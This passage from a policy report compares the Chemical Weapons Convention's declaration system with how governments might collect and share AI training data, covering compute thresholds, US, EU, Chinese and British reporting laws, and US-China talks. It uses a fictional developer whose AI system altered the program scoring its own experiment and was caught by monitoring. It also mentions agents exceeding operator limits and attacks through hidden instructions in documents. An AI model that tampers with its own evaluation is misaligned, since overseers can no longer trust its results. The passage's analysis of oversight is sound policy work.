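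This is a good answer to the complaint that FLOP don't measure risk, but it doesn't deal with drift. A filter still has to catch the developers worth asking. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis et al., 2025) estimates that training two near-frontier models, DeepSeek-R1 and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B, took about 4 × 10^24 and 5 × 10^24 FLOP. A filter set at 10^25 would have missed both. OpenAI would probably have been caught anyway because of its larger models, but DeepSeek, a Chinese company, might not have been.

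Governments could lower the threshold regularly. Al Ramiah and colleagues suggest a panel of experts that would revise it whenever a model matched earlier performance with less computing. To offset a threefold yearly gain in efficiency, a threshold of 10^26 FLOP would have to fall to 3.7 × 10^24 within three years. About 1,400 accelerators of the kind Larkmoor uses could reach that total in 90 days. Many more organisations could afford that, so the list of developers would grow as the threshold fell.

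The list would get longer even if the threshold stayed the same, because developers keep building bigger clusters. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) gives a median forecast of 81 models above 10^26 FLOP and 165 above 10^25 by the end of 2028. A fixed threshold could therefore cover many ordinary models while missing more capable new ones trained with less compute. The CWC's members took more than 12 years to settle their rules on dilute mixtures, and governments would have to work much faster to adjust an AI threshold every year.

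#### Counting companies or capabilities instead

Another option is to choose companies rather than models. Carnegie Endowment (2025), a think tank, proposes regulating frontier AI developers once their yearly spending on AI research, or on computing, passes a certain amount. Such a rule would still have covered OpenAI when it trained GPT-5, since its spending was rising while its final training run shrank. Spending also changes less abruptly than training methods do. It works less well for a state laboratory that publishes no accounts, or for a small firm that fine-tunes someone else's model. And because salaries and electricity prices vary by country, the same spending threshold would cover different amounts of work.

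The Center for Data Innovation, another think tank, wants the definition to be based on capability instead, so that rules apply to whichever models are at the frontier at the time. In principle this comes closest to what governments worry about, but a developer cannot test a model before training it. A capability threshold therefore could not trigger the advance notice that the CWC requires for Schedule 2 and 3 chemicals. Governments would also have to agree on tests, and Barnett doubts that anyone can yet translate test scores into a level of risk.

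*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) describes any useful threshold as a compromise between what should attract scrutiny and what officials can measure. A combination of measures is probably best. Spending or total computing could determine which companies file, since a company cannot easily hide its size from its own government. Those companies could then report individual runs of any size, along with test results, so the declaration would include small runs with surprisingly good results.

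### What the chemical model cannot supply

No threshold solves the problem of copying. Training a frontier model may take 10,000 to 100,000 chips, according to Barnett, but a cluster of only a few can run it. He puts the weights of the leading openly available models at about one terabyte, which fits on a portable drive. Ordinary training also leaves copies of the weights on many chips, along with versions saved earlier in the run, called checkpoints.

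If a thief takes 2 tonnes of thiodiglycol from a plant, an inspector with a mass balance may notice the loss. But if a thief copies Larkmoor's weights, Larkmoor still has them and every figure in its declaration is still correct. Comparing exports with imports would not reveal the theft either, because the weights need not pass through a port. Inspectors could watch members destroy their declared chemical weapons, but Barnett calls the verifiable deletion of model weights an unsolved problem, so a government could not prove to others that it had got rid of a dangerous model.

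Declarations are most useful before and during training, when the work still needs a large building and a lot of electricity. Once a model exists, its developer can declare that it holds the weights but cannot truthfully promise that nobody else does.

The other gap is that no treaty defines a forbidden AI activity, so a government that read Larkmoor's declaration would have no ban to judge it against. Using a model to develop a nerve agent is already illegal under the CWC, because the treaty bans developing chemical weapons by any method. OPCW's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a report by a working group of its scientific advisers, accordingly treats AI as a tool that could help people design toxic chemicals and help the OPCW process declarations. But training a model that could design such chemicals breaks no international rule.

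The difficulty is partly that nobody knows how to write a rule against dangerous AI. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) says that governments would ideally ban it directly, but that this is "currently intractable" because people understand the dangers too poorly. The paper focuses instead on checking that nobody is using chips for very large training runs.

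Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which wants to halt the race to superhuman AI, have drafted a treaty on this basis. It would prohibit training runs above 10^24 FLOP and require approval and monitoring for those between 10^22 and 10^24. It would also forbid anyone to keep more than the equivalent of 16 H100 AI chips outside monitored sites. Scher and colleagues admit that the political will for it does not exist.

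States could at least compare declarations against a limit like this. Larkmoor's run would exceed it by a factor of 270. But the CWC caps quantity in this way only for Schedule 1 chemicals, which have almost no civilian use, whereas a training run of 10^24 FLOP can produce a model that people use mainly to write letters and computer code. For chemicals with large civilian markets, the CWC allows any quantity that fits a permitted purpose, but governments have not agreed on a list of permitted purposes for AI.

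Without either kind of rule, a foreign government that read the declaration would learn that Larkmoor's model had passed the level for cyberattacks. It could ask for an explanation or strengthen its defences, but it could not accuse Larkmoor's government of breaking a promise, because that government had never made one.

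## What governments already collect from AI companies and may pass on

Larkmoor AI would have no reason to fill in its declaration unless some office could require it. Under the CWC that office is the National Authority, which needs one kind of law that makes companies report and another that lets the government send the figures abroad. The United States came close to having the first kind for AI in 2024 and then gave it up. The European Union has it now. The United States, the European Union, China and Britain all lack a law written to reassure a rival government.

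### The American reporting rule of 2024

In October 2023 President Joe Biden signed Executive Order 14110, directing the Commerce Department to collect information from the companies developing the most capable AI models. The department's Bureau of Industry and Security took on the work. Its Treaty Compliance Division already handles chemical companies' CWC declarations. The bureau sent AI developers a compulsory survey on 26 January 2024. That September it proposed regular reporting in *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024), published in the Federal Register.

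The rule would have required a report for any training run of more than 10^26 operations. It would also have required one for acquiring a computing cluster with a theoretical top speed above 10^20 operations per second and links between its machines faster than 300 gigabits per second. BIS planned a separate survey for models trained mainly on biological sequences, for which Biden's order set a lower threshold of 10^23 operations. The rule covered anyone located in the United States and also the foreign branches of American companies, which the CWC would leave to the host country.

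| Step | Deadline |
|---|---|
| Notice of activity planned for the next six months | 15 January, 15 April, 15 July and 15 October |
| Answers to BIS's questions | 30 days after receiving them |
| Correction of an incomplete return | 14 days after BIS asks |
| Further clarification | 7 days after BIS asks |
| Confirmation that there is nothing new to report | Each of the next seven quarters |

Larkmoor's run of 2.7 × 10^26 operations would have exceeded the threshold. If the company had planned by autumn 2025 to start on 1 March 2026, its notice would have been due on 15 October. Even if BIS had taken until December to send its questions, it would have had the answers before training began. Larkmoor's cluster would not have been reportable, because the rule applied only to speeds above 10^20 operations per second and the cluster's top speed is exactly that.

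The figures reported under the proposal would also depend heavily on counting rules. BIS counted a multiplication followed by an addition, the basic step in training, as two operations. A government that counted it as one would halve every figure, so a run of 1.6 × 10^26 operations by BIS's method would become 8 × 10^25 and fall below the threshold without any false reporting. BIS counted fine-tuning as training but did not make clear whether a company should add the separate stages together.

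After each notice, BIS would have asked about four subjects:

- the training itself, and how the company protected it from sophisticated attackers
- who owned and held the model weights, and how they guarded them
- the results of red-team tests, in which testers try to make a model do harm, and what the company did about them
- anything else that affected safety or national security

The tests BIS had in mind covered, among other things, whether a model could help with biological weapons, find software flaws, or replicate itself. Together with the cluster reports, these questions covered most of what a rival government would want to know. The last question was broad enough to include the use of AI in AI research. BIS expected no more than 15 companies to exceed the thresholds and estimated the total burden at 5,000 hours a year, or about 330 hours per company if there were 15.

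The legal basis was the Defense Production Act of 1950, which lets the president demand information about industries that support national defence. BIS therefore justified the rule in military terms. It wanted to know whether arms manufacturers could get the best models, whether those models were reliable enough for uses where mistakes could kill people, and how to prepare for hostile states' use of AI. If Beijing received the same figures, it would find them less reassuring, though no less accurate, because it would know that Washington had collected them partly to strengthen its own forces.

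Section 705 of the Act forbids officials to disclose what companies report unless the president determines that withholding it is contrary to the national defence. A president could have sent Larkmoor's figures to China, but only after finding that secrecy was harming American defence. An arms control agreement might justify that finding. But because the decision would belong to one person, a foreign government could not count on receiving the next year's figures. The 1998 law on chemical weapons is more dependable because it lets officials hand over whatever the treaty requires.

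President Donald Trump revoked Biden's order on 20 January 2025, before BIS had issued a final rule, and none followed. *Executive Order on the Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use*, an entry in the AGORA database of AI laws and policies, lists the order as defunct. The Defense Production Act did not depend on the order, so a president could order the same survey again as long as Congress keeps renewing the Act.

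### What Washington receives now

US federal officials now see mostly what companies choose to show them. *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, an executive order Trump signed in June 2026, created a voluntary scheme for testing new models. A developer can give the government access to a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners. The scheme covers only models with advanced cyber capabilities, and the director of the National Security Agency uses a classified test to decide which models qualify. The order expressly rules out a mandatory licence.

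The administration settled the terms of the scheme in August, according to CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*, but had still not published them by 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. Anyone can read in the CWC how much thiodiglycol a plant may make before it has to report, but the test that decides which models the American scheme covers is secret, so a foreign government cannot know whether Larkmoor's model is covered.

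A small centre in the Commerce Department does much of the civilian testing. This autumn it was renamed from the Center for AI Standards and Innovation to the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), in line with Trump's order that officials stop using the term "artificial intelligence". It signed testing agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic in August 2024 and later renegotiated them, as MeriTalk's *CAISI Enters Security Testing Agreements With Google, Microsoft and xAI* reports. It added Google, Microsoft and xAI in May 2026. Digital Policy Alert's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation signed frontier AI national security testing* (2026) reports that officials can test models before and after release, and that developers may supply versions with the safeguards reduced or removed. Examining the model itself is better than relying on a declaration, but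 officials can do so only with companies that have agreed to it.

A foreign government would also ask who controls the testers. According to PBS News' *AP sources* (2026), the centre's staff were recently asked to report informally to a White House office. América TeVé's *Expertos de seguridad de IA de EEUU reportan a la Casa Blanca* attributes this to two former officials who spoke anonymously. It also reports that the centre has no permanent director and receives $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget. It adds that in August members of Congress began asking why the centre had stopped publishing its safety reports. Critics fear that the White House could soften or suppress findings, while others think a closer link could bring the centre more money. National Authorities are not independent either, but OPCW inspectors check their work, and nobody checks CAISI's.

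#### Reporting incidents

On 16 October 2026 the centre, the NSA and the federal cybersecurity agency published ten voluntary practices for companies to handle incidents that occur while they train and test AI agents, systems that carry out tasks by themselves. The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices* describes the last stage, in which companies share details of control incidents and near-misses with CAISSI and the NSA. A control incident is one in which an agent takes significant actions that nobody instructed and that break its operator's limits. National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* notes that the definition excludes actions an attacker caused, for example by hiding instructions in a document the agent reads.

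In August, Larkmoor's AI system altered the program that scored its experiment. If nobody told it to, this was probably a control incident, or at least a near-miss, and Larkmoor could report it. If a hacker had induced the change, it would not count. A foreign government would care about both cases, so a treaty that borrowed this definition of a control incident would need a separate entry for attacks.

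#### The accord and the trade regulator

On 29 September the heads of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. It commits them to controls on models during training and use, an internal team to check the controls, an external auditor, and an independent board committee, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders* (2026). Reports go to the committee, and none of the four layers reports to the government. At a later meeting with officials, the companies agreed to hire the auditors by 31 December 2026 and aimed to have the board committees meet by 31 January 2027, according to Reuters' *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*. Trump calls the accord "morally binding". If the companies keep to it, they will hold audited records that a future National Authority could ask for.

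The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the consumer protection and competition regulator, can compel companies to provide information. In *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026), Baker Botts expects the FTC's investigation of several AI companies to demand documents and testimony from executives. The US SAFE WEB Act of 2006 also gives the FTC unusually clear power to share confidential company files with foreign law enforcement agencies, mainly for cases of fraud and deception like those it pursues itself. That would help a foreign consumer agency investigating a misleading chatbot, but not a foreign ministry that wanted to know how much computing Larkmoor had used.

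For everything else, the main protection is the Trade Secrets Act, which makes it a crime for federal officials to disclose a company's secrets unless a law authorises them to. CAISSI could give its results for Larkmoor's model to another government if Larkmoor agreed. Without Larkmoor's consent, it would need a new statute, or a treaty and a law to implement it.

### State laws and the federal gap

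Some of the information that federal officials no longer require now goes to state governments. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies to anyone who has trained or started to train a model using more than 10^26 operations. Unlike the BIS proposal, it clearly counts the computation used for later fine-tuning and other major changes toward that total. Developers must publish a report on each new model, and those with yearly revenue above $500 million must also publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks. Developers may leave out trade secrets.

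About every three months, the larger developers also privately send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessments they have made of catastrophic risk from using their own models internally. These summaries matter because a developer's most capable model may be one it has not released. All frontier developers must report a critical safety incident within 15 days, or warn an appropriate authority within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury.

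California's SB 53 defines critical incidents narrowly. A theft of weights counts only if it leads to death or injury, so Larkmoor would not have to report losing its weights to a foreign intelligence service that did nothing visible with them. Larkmoor's altered scoring program would count only if the system had deceived its developer in a way that showed a materially greater risk of catastrophe, and a system caught the same day probably would not meet that test.

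New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, gives developers 72 hours instead of 15 days to report an incident and sets up an oversight office in the state's financial regulator. Illinois has gone further with SB 315, which Crowell & Moring single out for requiring safety audits. These audits are the closest equivalent in American state law to an inspector checking a declaration against a plant's records, but the auditors would have no duty to meet the Chinese government's requirements.

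California exempts the incident reports and risk summaries from public records requests. Its officials may pass incident reports to the governor, the legislature, other state agencies and the federal government, but must first weigh the risks to trade secrets, cybersecurity and national security. The permitted recipients do not include foreign governments or international bodies. From 2027 the Office of Emergency Services must publish a yearly summary of incidents without naming companies, but there are so few developers that readers may guess the names.

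#### Why California cannot be a National Authority

The US Constitution bars states from making agreements with foreign powers without the consent of Congress. Even if California had the best information on a developer, it could not promise to share it abroad, and the State Department, which could make that promise, might have no right to the information. A treaty on AI would need either a federal reporting law or a requirement that US states forward what they receive to the federal government. California's law permits forwarding but does not require it.

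In December 2025 Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. Congress is considering the FRONTIER Act, which Crowell & Moring says contains many of the same principles as the accord and the state laws, including independent evaluation. A federal law could give a National Authority the power to request information from companies. It could also leave the country with less information than before if it cancelled the reports required by state laws without replacing them.

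Sofi (2026), in *The World Has Arms Control Regimes, But AI Companies Are Not Answering*, objects that companies keep their tests of whether their models could help build weapons to themselves. He notes that the OPCW has the relevant expertise but cannot make a firm in San Francisco hand over its results. He wants developers to submit them to an outside body, under rules that apply to the whole industry. He is largely right about the United States, where state laws require frameworks and summaries and federal testers rely on companies' consent. His claim that no existing law specifically addresses these tests is weaker for Europe.

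### The European Union

The EU's AI Act puts duties on developers of general-purpose AI models, which the European Commission has had the power to enforce since 2 August 2026. Developers of models released before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. The Commission's AI Office, which supervises these models, is the closest existing equivalent for AI to a National Authority under the Chemical Weapons Convention.

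A developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model has passed, or will pass, 10^25 FLOP of training. The law then presumes that the model poses a "systemic risk". Larkmoor's run would be 27 times over that line. If Larkmoor sells the model in Europe, it must also keep technical documentation ready for the AI Office:

- the model's design and number of parameters
- how Larkmoor trained it, and on what data
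- the computing used, the training time and the energy consumed
- its test results and the methods behind them

Larkmoor must also assess and reduce serious risks, secure the weights and report serious incidents. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have signed a voluntary code of practice that fills in the details. Signatories agree to test for risks including chemical and biological weapons, send the AI Office a report on each model, and report serious cybersecurity breaches, including theft of weights, within five days. Under Sofi's test, an outside body with legal powers does receive weapons-related evaluations here, though it is a European regulator and not the OPCW.

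The Commission can demand documents, test a model itself or through independent experts, and ask for access to the source code. It can order a developer to reduce a risk or withdraw the model, and can fine it up to 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. These powers resemble an inspection, but the Act's rules for general-purpose models don't provide for visits to a data centre, so the Commission could examine Larkmoor's model closely and still have to rely on the company's word that its chips averaged 35 per cent of their top speed.

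A separate EU law on energy efficiency gives a rough view of capacity. Operators of data centres with at least 500 kilowatts of computing equipment must report their installed power and energy use each year, and the Commission publishes totals by country. The reports do not show what the computers were used for.

The AI Act applies to models sold or offered in Europe, wherever the developer trained them, whereas CWC declarations depend on where the plant is. Larkmoor would therefore report its American training run to Brussels but might not report it to Washington. If both governments had the figure, they could compare their records, much as the OPCW compares exports with imports. But the Act excludes models used only for military or national security purposes, and research done before a model reaches the market. It might not cover a model that Larkmoor kept for its own research, which might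 be the one a rival government worried about most.

#### Article 78

Article 78 of the EU AI Act requires officials to protect trade secrets and source code, and to delete data when they no longer need it. Like the OPCW, they may ask only for what is strictly necessary.

The same article allows the Commission and member states to exchange confidential information with regulators outside the EU if the exchange is necessary, it respects international and trade agreements, and the EU or the member state has a confidentiality arrangement with the other country that guarantees adequate protection. Of the places considered here, the EU has the clearest legal route for sending AI company data abroad. Before sending Larkmoor's training figure to a Chinese regulator, the Commission would have to conclude such an arrangement and be satisfied that the regulator would keep the figure from Larkmoor's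 Chinese competitors.

The article mentions regulators of other countries but not international organisations, so passing data to an AI version of the OPCW would need a separate legal basis. An international agreement signed by the EU could provide one. Member states would then have to decide whether to file declarations individually, as under the CWC, or leave this to the Commission, which has the expertise and powers for the largest AI models.

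### China

China has required companies to register public AI services since its Interim Measures for generative AI took effect in August 2023. A company whose chatbot or image generator could influence public opinion must carry out a security assessment and file it with the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, usually through a provincial office. The regulator has accepted hundreds of these filings and publishes the names of the services.

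Companies' filings with the Chinese regulator deal mostly with what a model will say. A national standard recommends a list of at least 10,000 blocked keywords and requires a bank of at least 2,000 test questions, covering risks such as subversion, discrimination and breaches of privacy. A company also describes its training data and how workers labelled it. No amount of training compute triggers a duty to report a run. The regulator may therefore know in detail how a model answers political questions, but much less about whether it can break into a power grid.

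Chinese inspectors can require a company to explain the source, scale and type of its training data and how its algorithms work, which is more than the filing forms cover. The measures exempt research and services that are not offered to the public in China, so routine filings do not cover internal models. The European rules may also leave them out.

China's National Authority for the CWC is in the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology, which also oversees the computing industry. It already knows how to collect company data for an international body, so it may be better suited to handle AI declarations than the internet regulator, whose main concern is content. Other governments would also learn something from the choice about what Beijing thought the declarations were for.

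The measures require officials who inspect AI services to keep commercial secrets confidential, and contain no provision for sending company filings to another government. China's Data Security Law forbids companies to give data stored in the country to foreign courts or law enforcement agencies without official approval, and requires the authorities to handle such requests under treaties or on the basis of equality and reciprocity. The government could agree to share the data by treaty, and a company could do little to object. The main obstacle is therefore political, and the harder question for a foreign government is whether it could trust the data it received.

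### Britain

Britain's AI Security Institute, part of the science and technology ministry, tests frontier models before and after release. It has no legal power to demand access and relies on agreements with developers. The American press puts its budget at about $80 million a year. Much of what it knows comes from its own tests rather than company forms, and nobody is required to tell it about a training run, a cluster or a stolen model. If Larkmoor refused to cooperate, the institute could test only the version the company sold to the public.

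No law specifically protects the secrecy of what AI companies share, as one does for chemical returns. The institute relies on its contracts, the general law of confidence and exemptions in the Freedom of Information Act for confidential and commercially sensitive material. A company that feared a leak could stop sharing, which protects the company well but makes the arrangement a weak basis for a treaty.

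Britain has worked with another government on company models. Its institute signed a cooperation agreement with its American counterpart in April 2024, and late that year the two jointly tested Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 before release. The two governments were close allies, and the companies had given both of them access, so no official had to override a trade secret. Sharing results with a rival would require either consent from the companies, which would have far more reason to refuse, or a law that made their consent unnecessary.

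### Which links exist

In the table, "voluntary" means that officials receive the information only if a company agrees to share it. The entries on sharing data abroad describe current law, which a treaty and its implementing legislation could change.

| Link in the CWC chain | US federal government | US states | European Union | China | Britain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Office that could act as a National Authority | BIS, with CAISSI for technical help | None, because states cannot make treaties | AI Office, or one in each member state | Industry ministry or internet regulator | AI Security Institute, if it had powers |
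| Legal duty on companies to report | Missing | In force in California; New York from January 2027 | In force | In force for public services | Missing |
| Size of training runs | Missing | Missing, beyond the 10^26 test for who is covered | Notice above 10^25 FLOP | On demand only | Missing |
| Computing clusters | Missing | Missing | Power and energy use only | Not in model filings | Missing |
| Dangerous-capability tests | Voluntary | Summaries | Documentation on request | Mainly tests of content | Voluntary |
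| Serious incidents | Voluntary | Required, with a high bar | Required | No AI-specific report in model filings | Voluntary |
| Official checks on the company's account | Voluntary testing | Audits in Illinois | Commission can test models | Regulator can inspect | Voluntary testing |
| Protection of company secrets | General trade-secret law | Exemption from public records requests in California | Article 78 | Duty on officials | Contracts and general law |
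| Legal route to a foreign government | Company consent, or the FTC's power in consumer cases | Only through the federal government | Article 78, with a confidentiality arrangement | None in the AI rules; by treaty | Company consent |
| International body to receive the data | Missing | Missing | Missing | Missing | Missing |

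## How AI declarations could pass between states and be checked

In Larkmoor AI's declaration, a rival government would probably look first at the training run of 2.7 × 10^26 FLOP between 1 March and 29 May 2026. Even if Larkmoor's own government could lawfully collect that figure and share it abroad, it would have no established way to send it. Governments could set up an international secretariat like the OPCW's, exchange figures directly, work through their national AI institutes, or leave Larkmoor to publish the figure itself.

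### One training run, four routes

#### An international secretariat

Under a system modelled on the OPCW's, Larkmoor would report the run to its government, which would file the report with a secretariat whose staff take instructions from no state. The staff would see the exact figure and dates. A rival government would see much less, perhaps only that Larkmoor had completed a run of between 10^26 and 10^27 FLOP. It could not tell whether the run was twice the size of its own companies' largest or half the size. In exchange, it would get an independent check, because inspectors could visit the data centre and compare the declared figure with the company's logs. Larkmoor and its government could still agree on a false figure, but they would have to forge the logs as well.

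Governments would first have to agree on who runs the secretariat. In July 2026 China launched the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization, based in Shanghai. It has since grown from 29 members to 37, mostly in the Global South, according to The Standard's *Handshakes and the ‘Silicon Curtain’*. The United States leads Pax Silica, a non-binding arrangement with 26 signatories that aims to secure AI supply chains and reduce dependence on China. A secretariat attached to either group would look partisan to the other, although Kazakhstan belongs to both.

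#### Direct exchange

Two governments could exchange figures directly, as the United States and Russia did for nuclear weapons under the START treaties, which combined data exchanges with satellite monitoring and visits to each other's sites. Wasil and colleagues recount that inspectors under the first treaty stayed at certain facilities around the clock and checked every vehicle and container large enough to carry an item the treaty limited. A joint commission of diplomats, military officials and technical experts met in confidence, usually several times a year, and could settle a dispute only if both sides agreed.

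The rival government would see Larkmoor's full figure, and companies in third countries would see nothing. But no neutral party would check the figures, so either government could falsify its own, and either could end the exchange. Russia halted inspections under the latest treaty, New START, in August 2022 and suspended its participation the following February, citing Western support for Ukraine. The United States then revoked the Russian inspectors' visas. Both governments said they would respect the warhead limits, but each had lost much of its ability to check the other's compliance. The OPCW kept inspecting factories in both Britain and Russia after the Salisbury attack, because neither of those governments runs it.

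#### National AI institutes

Larkmoor could give its country's AI institute access to the model, and the institute could share its findings with its counterparts abroad, much as Britain and the United States did when they jointly tested two American models in 2024. Specialists on both sides would know, for example, that the figure of 2.7 × 10^26 FLOP leaves out the experiments before the final run, so they would be less likely to misread it. They might also receive test results, which are better evidence of danger than the size of the run.

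The partner institute would receive only what Larkmoor and its government agreed to share. That might not include the size of the run, since an institute can test a model without knowing how large the run was. Larkmoor could supply a weaker version of the model, and its government could edit the results. China was not a founding member of the institutes' international network in November 2024, so for now the network mainly reassures governments that already trust each other.

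#### Publication by the company

If Larkmoor posted the figure on its website, every government and competitor would see it on the same day. Officials could not alter the figure before other governments saw it, although they might order the company not to publish. Larkmoor would leave out whatever it considered sensitive, and it could stop publishing at any time or make up the figure on its own. Outside researchers could challenge a false figure, but they work from estimates, and Epoch AI describes its own figures for OpenAI's models as uncertain.

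| Route | What the rival government receives | What it loses | Who could falsify the figure | Who might catch them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| International secretariat | Larkmoor's name and a range | The exact figure | Company, or company and government together | Inspectors |
| Direct exchange | The exact figure and dates | A neutral check; the data itself if relations sour | Company or government | The rival's own inspectors and spies |
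| AI institutes | Test results, perhaps the figure | Anything the company or its government withholds | Company or government | The partner institute, if it can test the model |
| Company publication | Whatever the company posts | Anything commercially sensitive | Company alone | Researchers, employees and investors |

The institutes could be useful alongside any of the other arrangements, but only the secretariat and the direct exchange could include a right to inspect a rival's data centres.

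### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

The United States and China have begun talking directly about AI, but neither has described a system that would pass on Larkmoor's figure. On 20 September 2026, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent met Chinese Vice-Premier He Lifeng in New York and proposed a system for alerting each other to AI incidents. The alerts would cover incidents that threaten national security, according to *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety* (Lim and Kok, 2026). *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the two sides kept chip export controls out of the discussion and that Beijing did not immediately say whether it accepted. The meeting was part of a round of trade talks, and *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (Global Times, 2026) reports that China's commerce ministry called it the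 first AI dialogue held under that arrangement.

President Xi Jinping visited the United States later that week. China's state news agency, Xinhua, reported in *Urgent* (2026) that the two governments agreed to hold a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI, with the next round in November, and to open a communication channel for AI incidents. The White House called the talks the "Super Intelligence Dialogue", using Trump's preferred term, according to Berkowitz's *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). It also confirmed the incident channel, according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026).

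On 10 November, Bessent said he expected the two sides to "exchange best practices for evaluating and testing advanced models before their release" (The Straits Times, *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*, 2026). Best practices are methods, so China would learn how American testers look for dangerous abilities but not what they found in Larkmoor's model.

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed to involve humans in every major military decision that uses AI, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. Xinhua's more general account, quoted in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026), was that Xi had told Trump the two countries should work together to keep AI under human control. VOA's *US, China leaders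 agree on human control of military SI* reports that no written statement from the talks included the military agreement.

The next day Trump announced that he and Xi would create "joint guardrails" on AI, but KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) reports that he gave no details of their content or timing. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* notes that the governments have not explained how anyone would monitor compliance with the military agreement or decided which operations count as major. The two presidents were due to meet again in December at the G20 summit in Miami.

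The incident channel is the most concrete result, but governments can use it to share only what they know. American companies report incidents to federal officials voluntarily, and the officials would have to decide whether to tell Beijing. They would have little reason to mention Larkmoor's altered scoring program, which monitoring software caught the same day. If someone stole Larkmoor's weights, officials might suspect China and say nothing while they investigated.

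Silence on the channel would also be hard to interpret, because it could mean that nothing had happened or that a government had not reported an incident. The CWC's "nil" declarations suggest a remedy. If each government had to confirm every three months that it knew of no serious incident, a government hiding one would have to make a false statement, which the other side could later hold against it.

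### Proposals modelled on the OPCW

Al Ramiah and colleagues, one of whom belongs to the campaign group PauseAI, want a much stronger system than the one Washington and Beijing are discussing. Their "Compute Pause Button" would let governments stop large training runs anywhere in the world. They cite the CWC and the OPCW as models, along with nuclear safeguards and export controls, and compare the system's three stages to income tax. Governments first write the rules, such as limits on the number of chips and the size of runs, as a tax code defines income. They then enforce the rules in advance, as employers withhold tax from wages. Auditors later check that everyone complied.

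OPCW inspectors work almost entirely at the auditing stage. Calder's reactors have no device that would stop them from making a forbidden chemical. Al Ramiah and colleagues propose such devices for AI chips, including hardware that caps the amount of computing and chips that need a licence to operate. They also want a global registry that tracks advanced chips from factory to buyer, with identity checks on anyone who buys computing. By contrast, the CWC's trade figures record tonnes and countries but don't track individual drums.

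Wasil and colleagues draw lessons from their case studies about who would control an AI agency and why countries would join. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the nuclear counterpart of the OPCW, reserves 13 of its 35 board seats for states with advanced nuclear technology. The United States and China would probably expect something similar in an AI agency. Most countries have no frontier AI developer and would gain little from reading declarations, so Wasil and colleagues suggest offering them safe AI applications, as the OPCW offers help with peaceful chemistry.

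They also mention proposals for an international body that certifies national regulators. Under that arrangement, Larkmoor's figure might never leave the country. A foreign government would learn that Larkmoor's regulator met an agreed standard but would have to trust the regulator on everything else.

#### The case against copying the OPCW

President Trump is the most powerful critic of such bodies. At the Asia-Pacific summit in Shenzhen, he said the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of AI, VOA reports. He also said AI needed careful watching, and his agreement with Xi on guardrails shows that he is willing to bargain directly with Beijing. A bilateral arrangement is therefore more likely than a new secretariat while he is in office.

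An inspectorate also needs a rule to inspect against. Al Ramiah and colleagues accept this, writing that without clear rules verification has "no benchmark", and they acknowledge that their paper does not assume the political will exists. A secretariat set up before any limit on training could only collect figures. The figures might still help if the main danger were exaggerated fear. A government that believed Larkmoor had used 10^28 FLOP might slow its own programme if a neutral body told it the true figure was 37 times smaller. It might equally speed up if the figures showed that Larkmoor was further ahead than it had thought.

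The 2015 Iran nuclear deal shows that good inspections cannot save an agreement that one party no longer wants. The deal limited Iran's nuclear programme and gave the IAEA extensive access. The agency's reports confirmed that Iran was complying, but the United States withdrew in 2018. The Trump administration objected mainly to the deal's terms, which left out ballistic missiles and, in its view, restricted the nuclear programme too little. Some critics also doubted that inspectors would find secret work. An AI agency could likewise verify every declaration correctly and still lose members who disagreed with the agreement's limits.

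### Why small numbers break the secrecy rules

Under the CWC, a national total can hide one company's output if many companies contribute to it. Suppose Larkmoor's country has two other developers, both fictional, and publishes only the total for all three.

| Developer | Large training runs in 2026 (FLOP) |
|---|---|
| Larkmoor | 2.7 × 10^26 |
| Tarn | 5.0 × 10^26 |
| Ostrey | 1.3 × 10^26 |
| National total | 9.0 × 10^26 |

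Larkmoor subtracts its own figure from the total and learns that its two competitors used 6.3 × 10^26 FLOP between them. If satellite photographs or planning documents show that Tarn's data centre draws about four times as much power as Ostrey's, Larkmoor can split the 6.3 in the same proportion and get 5.0 and 1.3, which match the real figures. Actual estimates would be rougher, because developers spend different shares of their computing on training. A foreign government could make the same calculation from power estimates for all three sites. If Ostrey went out of business, Larkmoor could find Tarn's exact figure by subtraction.

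Ranges, the CWC's other way of reporting figures less precisely, would protect the three companies better, since all of them fall between 10^26 and 10^27 FLOP. But that range spans a factor of ten, and a rival government may care a great deal about where a company falls within it. Replacing names with codes, as the OPCW does in its files, would achieve little because there are only three names to guess from.

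An AI secretariat could keep the exact figures and answer governments' yes-or-no questions, such as whether any run had exceeded an agreed limit. It would also have to restrict the questions. Otherwise, a government could ask whether Larkmoor's run was above 5 × 10^26 FLOP, then whether it was above 2 × 10^26, and keep changing the limit to narrow down the figure. If each question halved the remaining range, ten questions would locate the figure to within about 10^24 FLOP.

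#### Inspecting everyone

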